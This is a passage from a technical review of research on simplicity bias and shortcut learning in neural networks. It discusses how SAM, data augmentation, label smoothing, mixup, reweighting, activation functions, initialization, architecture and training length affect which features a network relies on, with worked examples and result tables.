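Gangavarapu and colleagues treat more equal learning times as lower simplicity bias, and prove that SAM makes the times more equal early in training. The effect appears small in the equations. SAM's extra term also contains λ², so at any given weight v it slows every feature by the same factor. It changes the relative times only because weaker features grow to larger final weights. For example, if two features have strengths λ of 1 and 1/8, and their weights start at 0.1 and grow to 1 and 2, the weaker one takes about 68 times as long to learn under gradient descent and 67 times as long under SAM when 2ρ/√3 is 0.05. In their simulations, however, learning was more evenly spaced and test loss was lower with SAM.

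The two theories use "simplicity bias" to mean different things, so both can be right. Chang and Khanna compare a shared rule with memorization, while Gangavarapu and colleagues compare how fast a model learns strong and weak linear features. Neither analyzes the situation in MNIST-CIFAR, where an easy rule and a harder one fit the labels equally well.

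## Does data augmentation weaken the bias or strengthen it?

Data augmentation randomly alters the training examples, usually in a new way on each pass through the data. Cropping, recolouring or masking an image changes the input but not the label. Label smoothing changes only the label, making it slightly uncertain, and mixup blends both the images and the labels of two examples. Altering inputs can make a simple feature less reliable or a complex one easier to learn, while altering labels changes which outputs minimise the loss. Shah and colleagues used no augmentation in 2020, so their experiments don't show whether it weakens or strengthens the bias.

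### How altered inputs change the order of learning

Researchers usually explain data augmentation as a way to teach a network to ignore irrelevant changes, such as where an object sits in the picture. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) argues that it also changes which features the network learns before it memorizes the remaining examples. If most cows in a set of photographs face right, a network may learn to recognize right-facing cows and memorize the few that face left. Flipping pictures at random makes the two directions equally common.

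Their theory divides each image into patches. One patch contains one of K features, each of which indicates the label, and another contains strong noise unique to that image. The network can fit the image by learning the feature or by memorizing the noise. Learning the feature takes time proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of images that contain it. Memorizing takes time proportional to n/S, where n is the number of images and S grows with the strength of the noise. Ignoring constant factors, the network learns the feature before it memorizes the images only if

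ρ > S/n

Suppose there are 1,000 images and S is 100, so the cutoff is 10%. The network learns a feature that occurs in 80% of the images but not four others that occur in 5% each. If augmentation adds copies of each image with its feature changed to each of the other four, there are 5,000 images, and each feature occurs in 20% of them. The cutoff falls to 2%, and the network learns all five features.

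Shen and colleagues proved this for a two-layer convolutional network that trains on all the data at each step and has far more input dimensions than training examples. They compare the networks as soon as each fits its training data by a fixed margin, so a network might still learn the rare features if trained longer. The hard features in this theorem are rare rather than complex, since a single threshold would detect any of them.

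Their experiment with a shortcut addresses the question more directly. They added the same row of random pixel values to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, but at a different height for each class, such as row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs. In each epoch they moved the row up or down by at most two pixels and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The cat rows and dog rows still never overlapped, so the row predicted the class as well as before, but the shift made this shortcut less available. A ResNet-20 became more accurate on test pictures without the row. No test picture carried a misleading row, so the result doesn't show whether the network would have followed the animal or the row when they disagreed.

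*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) extended the theory to two common methods. Cutout blanks out part of an image. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to area. In their data, features are common, rare or extremely rare, and each image has one strongly noisy patch and several weakly noisy ones.

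Standard training learns the common features and then memorizes the strong noise in the remaining images. Cutout sometimes removes the patch with strong noise, which gives the network time to learn the rare features. It can't remove all the weak noise at once, so the network still memorizes the images with extremely rare features. On images whose feature it hasn't learned, the network does no better than guessing. If 80% of images have common features, 15% have rare ones and 5% have extremely rare ones, as in the simulation, test accuracy would be 90% for standard training and 97.5% for Cutout.

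CutMix learns all three kinds of feature. At the lowest possible CutMix loss, every patch of a training image, including the noisy ones, contributes equally to the output, however rare its feature. Oh and Yun note that memorizing the noisy patches could hurt accuracy in practice. Their proofs cover a network with only two hidden units, and here too every feature is a single direction in the input.

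### The shift from texture to shape

The best-known measurements on photographs concern texture and shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

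Standard random cropping, which can keep as little as 8% of a picture, made networks rely more on texture. Training on centre crops instead raised shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% for a ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, an older network. This is probably because a small crop often cuts off an object's outline but preserves its texture.

Other alterations had the opposite effect. The table shows a ResNet-50 as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith added one change after another.

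| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

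These effects were much larger than those of changing the architecture or the training objective. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy on sketches, which have little texture, stopped improving once the crops were larger, although shape bias rose by another 13.5 points. Changing the learning rate and weight decay produced a similar trade-off between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy. Cutout alone raised shape bias only to 21.4%, and rotating the pictures had no effect.

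It's doubtful that texture is simpler than shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained networks on large letters made of small letters, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture seems to come from ImageNet and the way researchers crop its images. These results therefore show that augmentation can change which feature a network relies on, but not that it overcomes a difference in simplicity.

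*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes the test itself, because its images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and the texture carries colour and fragments of shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With a modern training recipe, it kept 62% after the same shuffling. That recipe changed the augmentation, regularization and length of training together, so Burgert and colleagues can identify augmentation only as a likely contributor. A network trained on heavily altered pictures may also handle unfamiliar pictures better in general, whichever features it uses.

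### Why softened labels can favour a constant feature

The ordinary logistic loss keeps falling as the logit moves further toward the correct class. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite logit. If the target is 90% for the true class and 10% for the other, the minimum is where the network gives the true class a probability of 90%, which means a logit of log 9, or about 2.2.

Suppose a linear classifier has two features, each of which predicts every label. On class +1, the constant feature is always 1, while the noisy feature is 2 or 6 with equal probability. On class −1, the signs are reversed. The noisy feature separates the classes by a wider gap, but its value varies within each class. The table compares three choices of weights.

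| Weight on constant feature | Weight on noisy feature | Logits on class +1 | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 2.2 and 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 1.0 and 3.1 | 0.177 | 0.381 |
| 0.98 | 1.97 | 4.9 and 12.8 | 0.004 | 0.888 |

The first and last rows have the same overall weight size, and ordinary training with a penalty on that size would favour the last row, which depends mostly on the noisy feature. Smoothing favours the first row because any weight on the noisy feature makes the logits unequal, so at least one of them misses the target.

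Mixup has a similar effect. If it blends 60% of an example from class +1 with 40% of one from class −1, the label is always 60% class +1. The constant feature is always 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it can encode this proportion exactly, but the noisy feature can be anything from 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2 to 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved the general result for linear classifiers with two classes. Under label smoothing or mixup, the weight on the varying features shrinks to zero as the other feature becomes constant within each class. Under ordinary training with weight decay, at least half of the squared weight goes to the varying features if they separate the classes by more than the other feature does on essentially every example. For nonlinear networks, they proved only that the label smoothing or mixup loss is higher when outputs vary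 within a class, and this doesn't determine which feature the network uses.

Many shortcuts, such as a watermark or a coloured patch, are nearly constant, while an animal's shape varies from picture to picture. Chidambaram and Ge therefore set one colour value in the corner of each training image according to its class and left the test images unchanged. Linear classifiers had high test error at every strength of label smoothing and mixup, but much lower error with any amount of weight decay. They found the same pattern when they trained a network with one hidden layer on digits with faint background colours and reassigned the colours to different digits for the test.

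These experiments are weaker evidence against softened labels than they appear. The tested strengths of label smoothing and mixup started at zero, which is ordinary training without weight decay, and error was apparently high there too. If so, the comparison mainly shows that weight decay helped, not that label smoothing or mixup increased error. Weight decay also worked only when the background colours were faint.

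### When mixup helps with rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixup. In their data, most examples contain a common feature and a few contain a rare one instead, surrounded by noise. A network trained the standard way memorizes the noise in the rare examples and misclassifies about half of the test examples that contain the rare feature. With mixup, the test error falls almost to zero at some point in training.

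Mixup helps because some blended patches contain both features. As the network learns the common feature from such a patch, the same updates strengthen its response to the rare one. Most of this benefit comes early in training, and Zou and colleagues found that switching mixup off partway through worked as well or better. They also found on CIFAR-10 that mixing images and labels in different fixed proportions, 70% for the image and 80% for the label, gave a comparable gain.

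The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network with squared activations, trained on all possible pairs at a fixed mixing proportion. Rare examples make up about n^(−3/4) of the data, or roughly 10 in 10,000.

The two theories don't contradict each other, as Chidambaram and Ge explain. In Zou and colleagues' theory, the rare and common features are both constant whenever they occur and only the noise varies, so Mixup favours constant features in both theories. Each example also has only one of these features, so they never compete within an example. For photographs with a fixed watermark and a varying animal, the less favourable theory is the better guide, although its proof covers only linear classifiers.

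### Repeating the examples that the network learns late

Researchers can also change the data by repeating some examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for when this should matter. In a linear model, the shortcut dominates if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. The two sides are the average pull on each weight at the start of training. If the strengths are 1 and 0.6 and α is 95%, the shortcut wins by 0.9 to 0.6. Counting every contradicting example five times lowers α to about 79% and the left side to 0.58, so the core feature wins. Fully redundant data have no contradicting examples to repeat.

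Finding the right examples is harder when nobody has labelled the shortcut. In *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) trained a network for a few epochs and used its outputs to split each class into two clusters. They then duplicated the higher-loss cluster in each class, about 30% of CIFAR-10 in total, and restarted training. This lowered the error with both SGD and SAM and worked better than duplicating random examples, so the extra training steps don't explain the gain.

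On Waterbirds, the method improved accuracy on a balanced test set by 5.8%, close to SAM's 6.21%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't scramble the backgrounds in this dataset, so the model may have relied less on the background or become better at recognizing birds in general. Gangavarapu and colleagues used a similar method to fine-tune language models on mathematics and raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms under AdamW and Muon, but that task had no known shortcut.

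A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that 25% of the labels in the standard Colored MNIST are wrong and that Waterbirds has some wrong labels too. Repeating such examples would encourage the network to memorize them. The benefit of extra weight may also be temporary. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies rare classes in a simplified model and attributes the gain to more equal learning speeds during training, not to the solution reached at the end.

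### Does augmentation leave the data redundant?

How augmentation can affect the bias on fully redundant data depends on whether the altered examples are still redundant. In MNIST-CIFAR, mixup blends the digits in the same proportion as the labels, so the digit alone still predicts every blended label. If a mask covers the digit, only the vehicle predicts the label. CutMix can combine features from different classes by pasting the digit half of one image above the vehicle half of another, with the label split evenly between the two classes. On such an image, a network that relies on the digit and outputs a logit of 4 has a loss of about 2.02, while one that weighs both halves equally outputs a logit of zero and has a loss of 0.69.

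If this reasoning is right, CutMix should reduce reliance on the digit more than mixup does. One could test this by training a network with each method and then reversing the digit. Masking may reduce the reliance less than CutMix, because a network can learn to use the vehicle only when the digit is missing. Dragutinović and colleagues found this limited effect when they left the shortcut pixel out of some training images.

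Augmentation also has to alter the right feature. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) proposes finding the small regions that change a network's decision and building new training images from them. But those regions may show the object itself, and altering them could then remove the feature the network should learn.

If masking or CutMix does make a network use the vehicle, that won't refute the view that gradient training itself produces the bias, because the digit will no longer be enough to predict the label. The same is true of Yunis's blocking method. The result would fit the view that the data determine the bias, since in the compression account of Marty and colleagues, using the vehicle starts to save bits once the digit is missing or misleading.

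Label smoothing is a cleaner test of the training regime because it leaves the inputs unchanged. In the worked example, both features predict every label, and smoothing moves the classifier from relying mostly on the noisy feature to using only the constant one. The loss function can therefore change which feature a classifier relies on, even when the features are fully redundant. But each feature needs only a single threshold, so the example doesn't show that a different loss would lead a network to learn a more complex rule.

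## Do architecture, activation function and initialization change the outcome?

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained in 2020 all relied on the simplest feature, whatever their architecture, standard activation function or initial weight scale. Hermann and colleagues later called shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. But the 2020 tests covered only common designs, with no transformers and no activation function that repeatedly rises and falls as its input grows.

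### Learned activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear step that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input. The ReLU function bends only once, at zero. The logit has to change sign four times to separate a slab with five bands, so a ReLU network needs several units. A single unit with a wave-shaped activation could do it. The activation therefore partly determines how much harder a slab is than a threshold.

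Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for new activation functions instead of choosing among standard ones. They represented each function as straight segments joining about 50 points and adjusted the points' heights. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation held fixed, and an outer loop changed the activation to lower the trained network's loss on validation examples. They then fixed the activation and trained a new network with it in the ordinary way.

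Their shortcut test used a fully redundant, ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. They learned two activation functions, one using validation images on which only the digit was informative and the other using images on which only the photograph was. With ReLU, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units did no better than chance (10%) from the photograph. With the activation optimized for photographs, the same network trained on the same redundant images relied more on the photograph.

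Teney and colleagues conclude that SGD does not inevitably cause the bias. However, accuracy from the photograph stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. The network also came to rely mainly on the digit if training continued long enough, so the activation function affected the course of training more than the final result. The search also had an advantage because its validation images showed which feature to prefer. The effect was clearer when they limited how strongly each layer could amplify its input, and less distinct when they replaced the CIFAR photographs with pictures of house numbers.

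These results are compatible with the 2020 findings. Shah and colleagues tested no oscillating activations, and they trained until the loss was very low. By then, a temporary preference for the complex feature might have disappeared.

Some evidence also suggests that architecture favours simple functions independently of gradient descent. Luca Scimeca and colleagues reported in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) that simple solutions are abundant among the possible weight settings. As Paren (2026) summarizes their finding in *Sometimes less is more*, this abundance makes networks more likely to find simple solutions. Teney and colleagues found that the abundance depends on the activation function. Using a table of electricity data, they randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks and measured how much the output varied along lines between training examples. The perturbed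 networks computed more complex functions with the best learned activations than with ReLU.

A preference for complexity isn't always useful. On ordinary image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled GELU, a widely used smooth variant. When networks had to output the class as a number on a scale, the activation learned for house numbers raised accuracy on house numbers from 42.9% to 54.1%, but one learned for handwritten digits lowered it to 41.0%. The best activation depended on the data, which fits the third view.

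### Small and large initial weights

The size of the initial weights affects whether a network learns new internal features. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to w, so that it multiplies its input by w². To raise this factor by 1, w has to grow to about 1 if it starts at 0.01, but only to 10.05 if it starts at 10. A wide network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the labels while its hidden units stay almost as random as they began. This is the lazy regime. Small initial weights lead to the rich regime, in which the hidden units learn new features. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the learning rate and the output weights as other factors that influence the regime.

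Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analysed what happens when the weights start very small. Every example then has a gradient weight of about 0.5, and the hidden units hardly affect one another. The growth of a unit with incoming weights v depends on

G(v) = ½ × average of y φ(v, x)

where y is the label and φ(v, x) is the unit's output on input x. Units pointing in the directions where G is furthest from zero grow fastest and leave the rest behind. The network soon depends on a few directions, however many hidden units it has. These units then grow to ordinary size with little change in direction.

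Tsoy and Konstantinov analyzed the limit of training on data with an XOR pattern. The weights converge to a network that uses only the four directions found at the start, and every other feature's share of the total shrinks to zero, which they describe as forgetting. The result depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they support with simulations and partial proofs. Their symmetry conditions give the remaining coordinates the same distribution in both classes, so those coordinates can't predict the label on their own. The theorem therefore covers the loss of random features, not of a complex feature that competes with a simple one.

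Their image experiment did include such a feature. They trained a ResNet-18 on fully redundant, ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual. Decoded accuracy for the photograph peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% after the same training on plain CIFAR-10. It then fell by 8.1 points between epochs 64 and 256 when the refitted last layer had a small weight penalty. Without the penalty it didn't fall, but the refitted layer needed weights about 50 times as large, because the network still encoded the photograph but more faintly relative to the digit.

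Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest lazier training as a remedy, because it would preserve random features that a later classifier could use. They didn't test this remedy, and they warn that it may lower accuracy on ordinary data. They still found the bias when they used the standard initial scale instead of the reduced one.

Preserving random features also doesn't make a network rely on them. The second theorem of Morwani and colleagues shows that simplicity bias also occurs in the lazy regime. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarizes earlier theory in which the inductive biases of infinitely wide lazy networks are fixed at initialization and, for common architectures, strongly favour simple functions.

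Lazy training may even prevent a network from learning the harder rule. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned the abstract rule, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations that took a lot of data to learn.

### How long the initial scale matters

Initialization can change the outcome only if training doesn't erase its effect. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5. The table gives the gap between the best and worst test accuracy across these scales for a ResNet-9 with batches of 128. The first four rows use a learning rate of 0.001.

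| Training | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 |

With plain SGD, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

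A network with two weights, a and b, and output abx shows why more training time doesn't help. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² at the value set by the starting weights. A weight penalty shrinks this difference exponentially. The randomness of small batches also shrinks it, but only in proportion to Kη²/B, where K is the number of steps, η the learning rate and B the batch size. The corresponding quantity is Kηλ for a penalty of strength λ, and Kη for Adam. When η is 0.001, Kη²/B grows very slowly during training. Das and colleagues use these expressions to organize their results and don't present them as a theorem about ResNets.

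The Boolean experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues fit this pattern. Changing the initialization affected the encoding of the complex feature much more under SGD than under Adam.

Das and colleagues measured ordinary test accuracy, not reliance on a shortcut, so their results don't show which initial scale would weaken the bias. They do suggest that lazier training lowers accuracy, since accuracy was lowest at the largest scale. They also suggest that a standard recipe would remove much of any benefit from a special initial scale.

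### Learning features one after another

Small initial weights also make a network learn its features one at a time. If all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero too, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layers. This point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions nearby. If a network starts close to the saddle, its loss barely changes until one feature has grown enough to lower it sharply. The network may then approach another saddle, where the loss levels off again until the next feature grows. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

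In the linear network from the analysis of Muon, gradient descent learns each component sooner when the initial weights are larger. From a starting strength of 0.001, a component of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and one of strength 1 at time 3.45. From a starting strength of 0.1, the times are 0.46 and 1.10. Larger initial weights therefore shorten the gap between these times, although the stronger component is still learned first.

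A 2026 paper by Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham, cited by *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), attributes a simplicity bias across neural network architectures to these dynamics. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* reviews narrower formal results, which cover linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. The full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

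Sequential learning alone wouldn't produce extreme simplicity bias, because the network could still learn the complex feature later. Gradient starvation is needed to explain why it may never do so.

### Width and weight penalties

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies how a penalty on squared weights affects reliance on a shortcut. In its linear model, the label depends only on the core feature, but the shortcut is correlated with that feature. With enough data and no penalty, the model puts essentially no weight on the shortcut. With a penalty, it puts some weight there, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

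Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the best weights are as follows.

| Penalty | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Shortcut weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking how strongly the output still follows the shortcut. This measure rises and then falls as the penalty grows. In the example, it falls only because the whole output shrinks, while the shortcut's weight keeps rising relative to the core feature's. They also prove, under certain conditions, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still increasing. Choosing a penalty by validation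 loss would therefore produce a model with some reliance on the shortcut.

Width can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a very wide network with fixed random hidden weights, an extreme case of lazy training. They proved that its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty, which is larger for more nonlinear activations. With no explicit penalty, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, and the network relied on the shortcut. For an almost linear activation, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero. The tanh result is further evidence against lazy training as a general remedy. The result for the almost linear activation agrees with Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear networks have no preference for the more available feature.

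An almost linear network wouldn't solve extreme simplicity bias, though, because it couldn't compute a slab. In this theory, the core feature needs only a linear rule, and a shortcut is "simple" if its variation is concentrated in a few directions. The theory also excludes full redundancy, where nothing in the data distinguishes the features.

Barsbey and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since an L2 penalty made their ResNet-18 rely less on shortcuts. But the two models behave differently without a penalty. The linear model already follows the correct rule, so a penalty can only move it away from that rule. A ResNet relies on the shortcut and can memorize the exceptions, and a penalty makes that memorization harder.

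### When a larger network helps

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that networks with more parameters than they need are more prone to shortcuts because they may memorize the examples that lack the shortcut. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, found that this depends on the task. They trained fully connected networks of different widths and depths on points in a plane, where most examples linked the label to a second variable and the rest broke the link.

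When one straight line was enough to predict the label, networks avoided the shortcut even if it gave the wrong label for only about 1% of examples. When the correct boundary was more complex than the shortcut's, larger networks relied less on the shortcut. But when the classes overlapped, so that no correct rule could classify every example, larger networks relied on the shortcut more, especially if it gave the wrong label for few examples.

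A likely explanation is that extra capacity helps when there is a complex rule to learn and is otherwise used for memorization. Capacity alone can't be enough, since even a very wide network ignored the slabs in the 2020 tests. Sreekumar and Boddeti's data always included examples that broke the link, and most of their comparisons gave these examples extra influence by putting them in separate batches.

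### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which should influence one another. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared both with fully connected networks on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Vision transformers were the most susceptible to shortcuts and convolutional networks the least. The study also found that small learning rates favoured meaningful features over shortcuts, the opposite of Barsbey and colleagues' result.

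Differences within an architecture family can also matter. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of transformer trained on photographs tinted a different colour for each class. On untinted photographs, a transformer that selects which patches to process appeared more robust than DeiT, a standard vision transformer, especially when it could process more of the image. This test doesn't show which feature either network would follow if the tint were misleading.

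Comparisons of pretrained models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in what they have already learned. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore tests whether a cue's reliability predicts reliance on it within each model family, rather than ranking the families.

Paren compared small GPT-style transformers with fully connected networks under more controlled conditions. Each feature was a parity, which is 1 if a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Longer strings make the rule harder to find, and random errors make it less predictive. The transformers handled noise better but had difficulty learning complex, fully predictive rules. Fully connected networks were better at learning those rules but worse at handling noise, and they improved steadily with more data.

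Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the two networks differed in more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, with a lower learning rate, dropout and weight decay. Paren also cites a 2025 theorem by Han and Ghoshdastidar showing that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant bits where a fully connected network of equal size can't, which is a reason to expect the opposite result.

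More data could make the transformers worse. A model twice as wide, trained for twice as many steps on 30 times as many examples, was less accurate than the smaller one. Its training accuracy was also low, so Paren attributes this to slow learning. Marty and colleagues' prediction that more data favours complex rules therefore holds only if the network trains long enough to find them. However, the data-size experiments used one feature at a time, so they measure what a network can learn but don't show which of two features it would rely on.

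### Evidence from language models

Little controlled evidence exists for large language models. A suitable experiment would change the architecture, activation or initialization while keeping a simple and a complex feature equally predictive. A low loss on a piece of text doesn't by itself show which feature the model used, though Gangavarapu and colleagues assume it means the model has learned the easiest one, such as a familiar phrase.

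The closest test of lazier training is in *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation. It adapted existing Llama, Qwen and Mistral models by training either all of their weights or only the final part. It then removed or altered a shortcut and counted how many predictions changed. In the largest difference the paper highlights, about 11% of predictions changed for a Qwen model with all its weights trained, and none changed when only the final part was trained. Reliance on the shortcut was low overall, and this count misses any influence too small to change a prediction. The study also didn't test the shortcut against an equally predictive complex feature.

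The results on model size come from a different kind of model, the Chronos family of forecasting models. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) presented these models with a simple and a complex continuation of the same series. The largest model preferred the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones did. Both continuations are valid, so the test measures a preference for simplicity rather than reliance on a shortcut.

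## Does longer training bring in the harder feature?

A network can learn the simple feature first and still learn the complex one later, so the order of learning doesn't show which feature it relies on in the end. An early study of this order, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), compared networks with linear classifiers throughout training on two-class tasks, mostly built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 task, when the network caught up with the best linear classifier, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information that the network's predictions gave about the label. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The networks went on to learn more complex rules, but they kept the linear one even after fitting every training example.

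The networks of Shah and colleagues never moved on to the complex features, which seemed to contradict the idea that longer training brings them in. Most of the difference comes from the data. A linear rule makes many mistakes on photographs, so a network has to learn something else to lower its loss, whereas the simple feature makes no mistakes on fully redundant data. The results do conflict on the noisy slab data, where the linear rule was wrong on 5% of examples and the networks memorized many of these instead of learning a slab.

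How long the later stages take depends on whether the complex rule can be learned in small steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the "leap", the largest number of new inputs that a network has to learn at once. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one input to the term before, while the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs, and prove a version of this for some functions. With 50 inputs and constants ignored, the formula gives 2,500 for the sum and 6.25 million for the product.

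### Fully redundant data

On fully redundant data, gradient starvation weakens the training signal without ever removing it. Suppose a single weight on the shortcut determines the logit z, which starts at zero. Under the logistic loss and very small steps, z grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^z), which gives

z + e^z = 1 + t

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The logit therefore grows only about as fast as the logarithm of t.

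| Time t | Logit | Weight on each example's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The first row is roughly where Shah and colleagues stopped training. The gradient weight, summed over time, equals the logit, so the total push towards any other useful feature also grows by about 4.6 with each row. Going from 100 to 10,000 gives the complex feature as much additional push as the first 100 did.

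Whether that is enough depends on how the complex feature grows. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, analysed a small network in which it eventually wins. Their subject is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of deleted examples from a trained model. After the deletion, the remaining data are fully redundant, with a linear shortcut of size c and an XOR feature whose two inputs are ±√ε. If P is the total push so far and δ the starting size of the XOR weights, the logit on the correct side is

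c²P + εδ² sinh(2εP)

The first term comes from the shortcut and grows in proportion to P. The second comes from XOR and grows exponentially, so the shortcut's share of the logit goes to zero.

However, the wait can be very long. With c = 1, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.01 at a time of about 100, when XOR contributes less than 2% of the logit. XOR's contribution matches the shortcut's only after a time of more than 200 million.

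The design of the network also favours XOR. The shortcut acts through a single weight, while the XOR part squares its weighted inputs, so the XOR weights grow faster as they get larger. In an ordinary two-layer network, the shortcut would pass through two trained layers, so its weights would also grow faster as they got larger. For very wide ReLU networks of that kind, Morwani and colleagues proved the opposite result under their conditions. The counterexample shows that gradient descent does not always lead to permanent reliance on the simple feature, but it gives little reason to expect a change within any practical training run.

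### Data with contradicting examples

Examples that contradict the simple feature keep the gradient from fading, so the network eventually has to learn the complex feature or memorize the exceptions. Qiu and colleagues ruled out memorization by drawing new examples at every step. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on Boolean data, where the features were either parities (products of several inputs) or staircases (sums of products, each with one more input than the last).

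The networks learned the core feature even when only 1% of examples contradicted the shortcut, but the shortcut delayed them. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, and even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Training time changed little with the strength of the shortcut up to a threshold, then rose sharply.

Part of the delay follows from the loss. If a share p of examples contradicts the shortcut, a network that uses only the shortcut does best with a logit of size log((1 − p)/p). Once it has reached that point, the gradient towards the core feature is smaller than it would be with an uninformative shortcut by a factor of

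4p(1 − p)

This is 0.36 when p is 10%, 0.04 when p is 1% and 0.004 when p is 0.1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold: the shortcut has the larger initial gradient only if it is strong enough, and gradient descent does not easily repurpose hidden units that have already learned a strong shortcut.

In these networks, separate groups of hidden units learned the shortcut and the core feature. When the shortcut was strong, its units kept their weights long after the network had learned the core feature. When the two features agreed on only about 60% of examples, the network partly forgot the shortcut.

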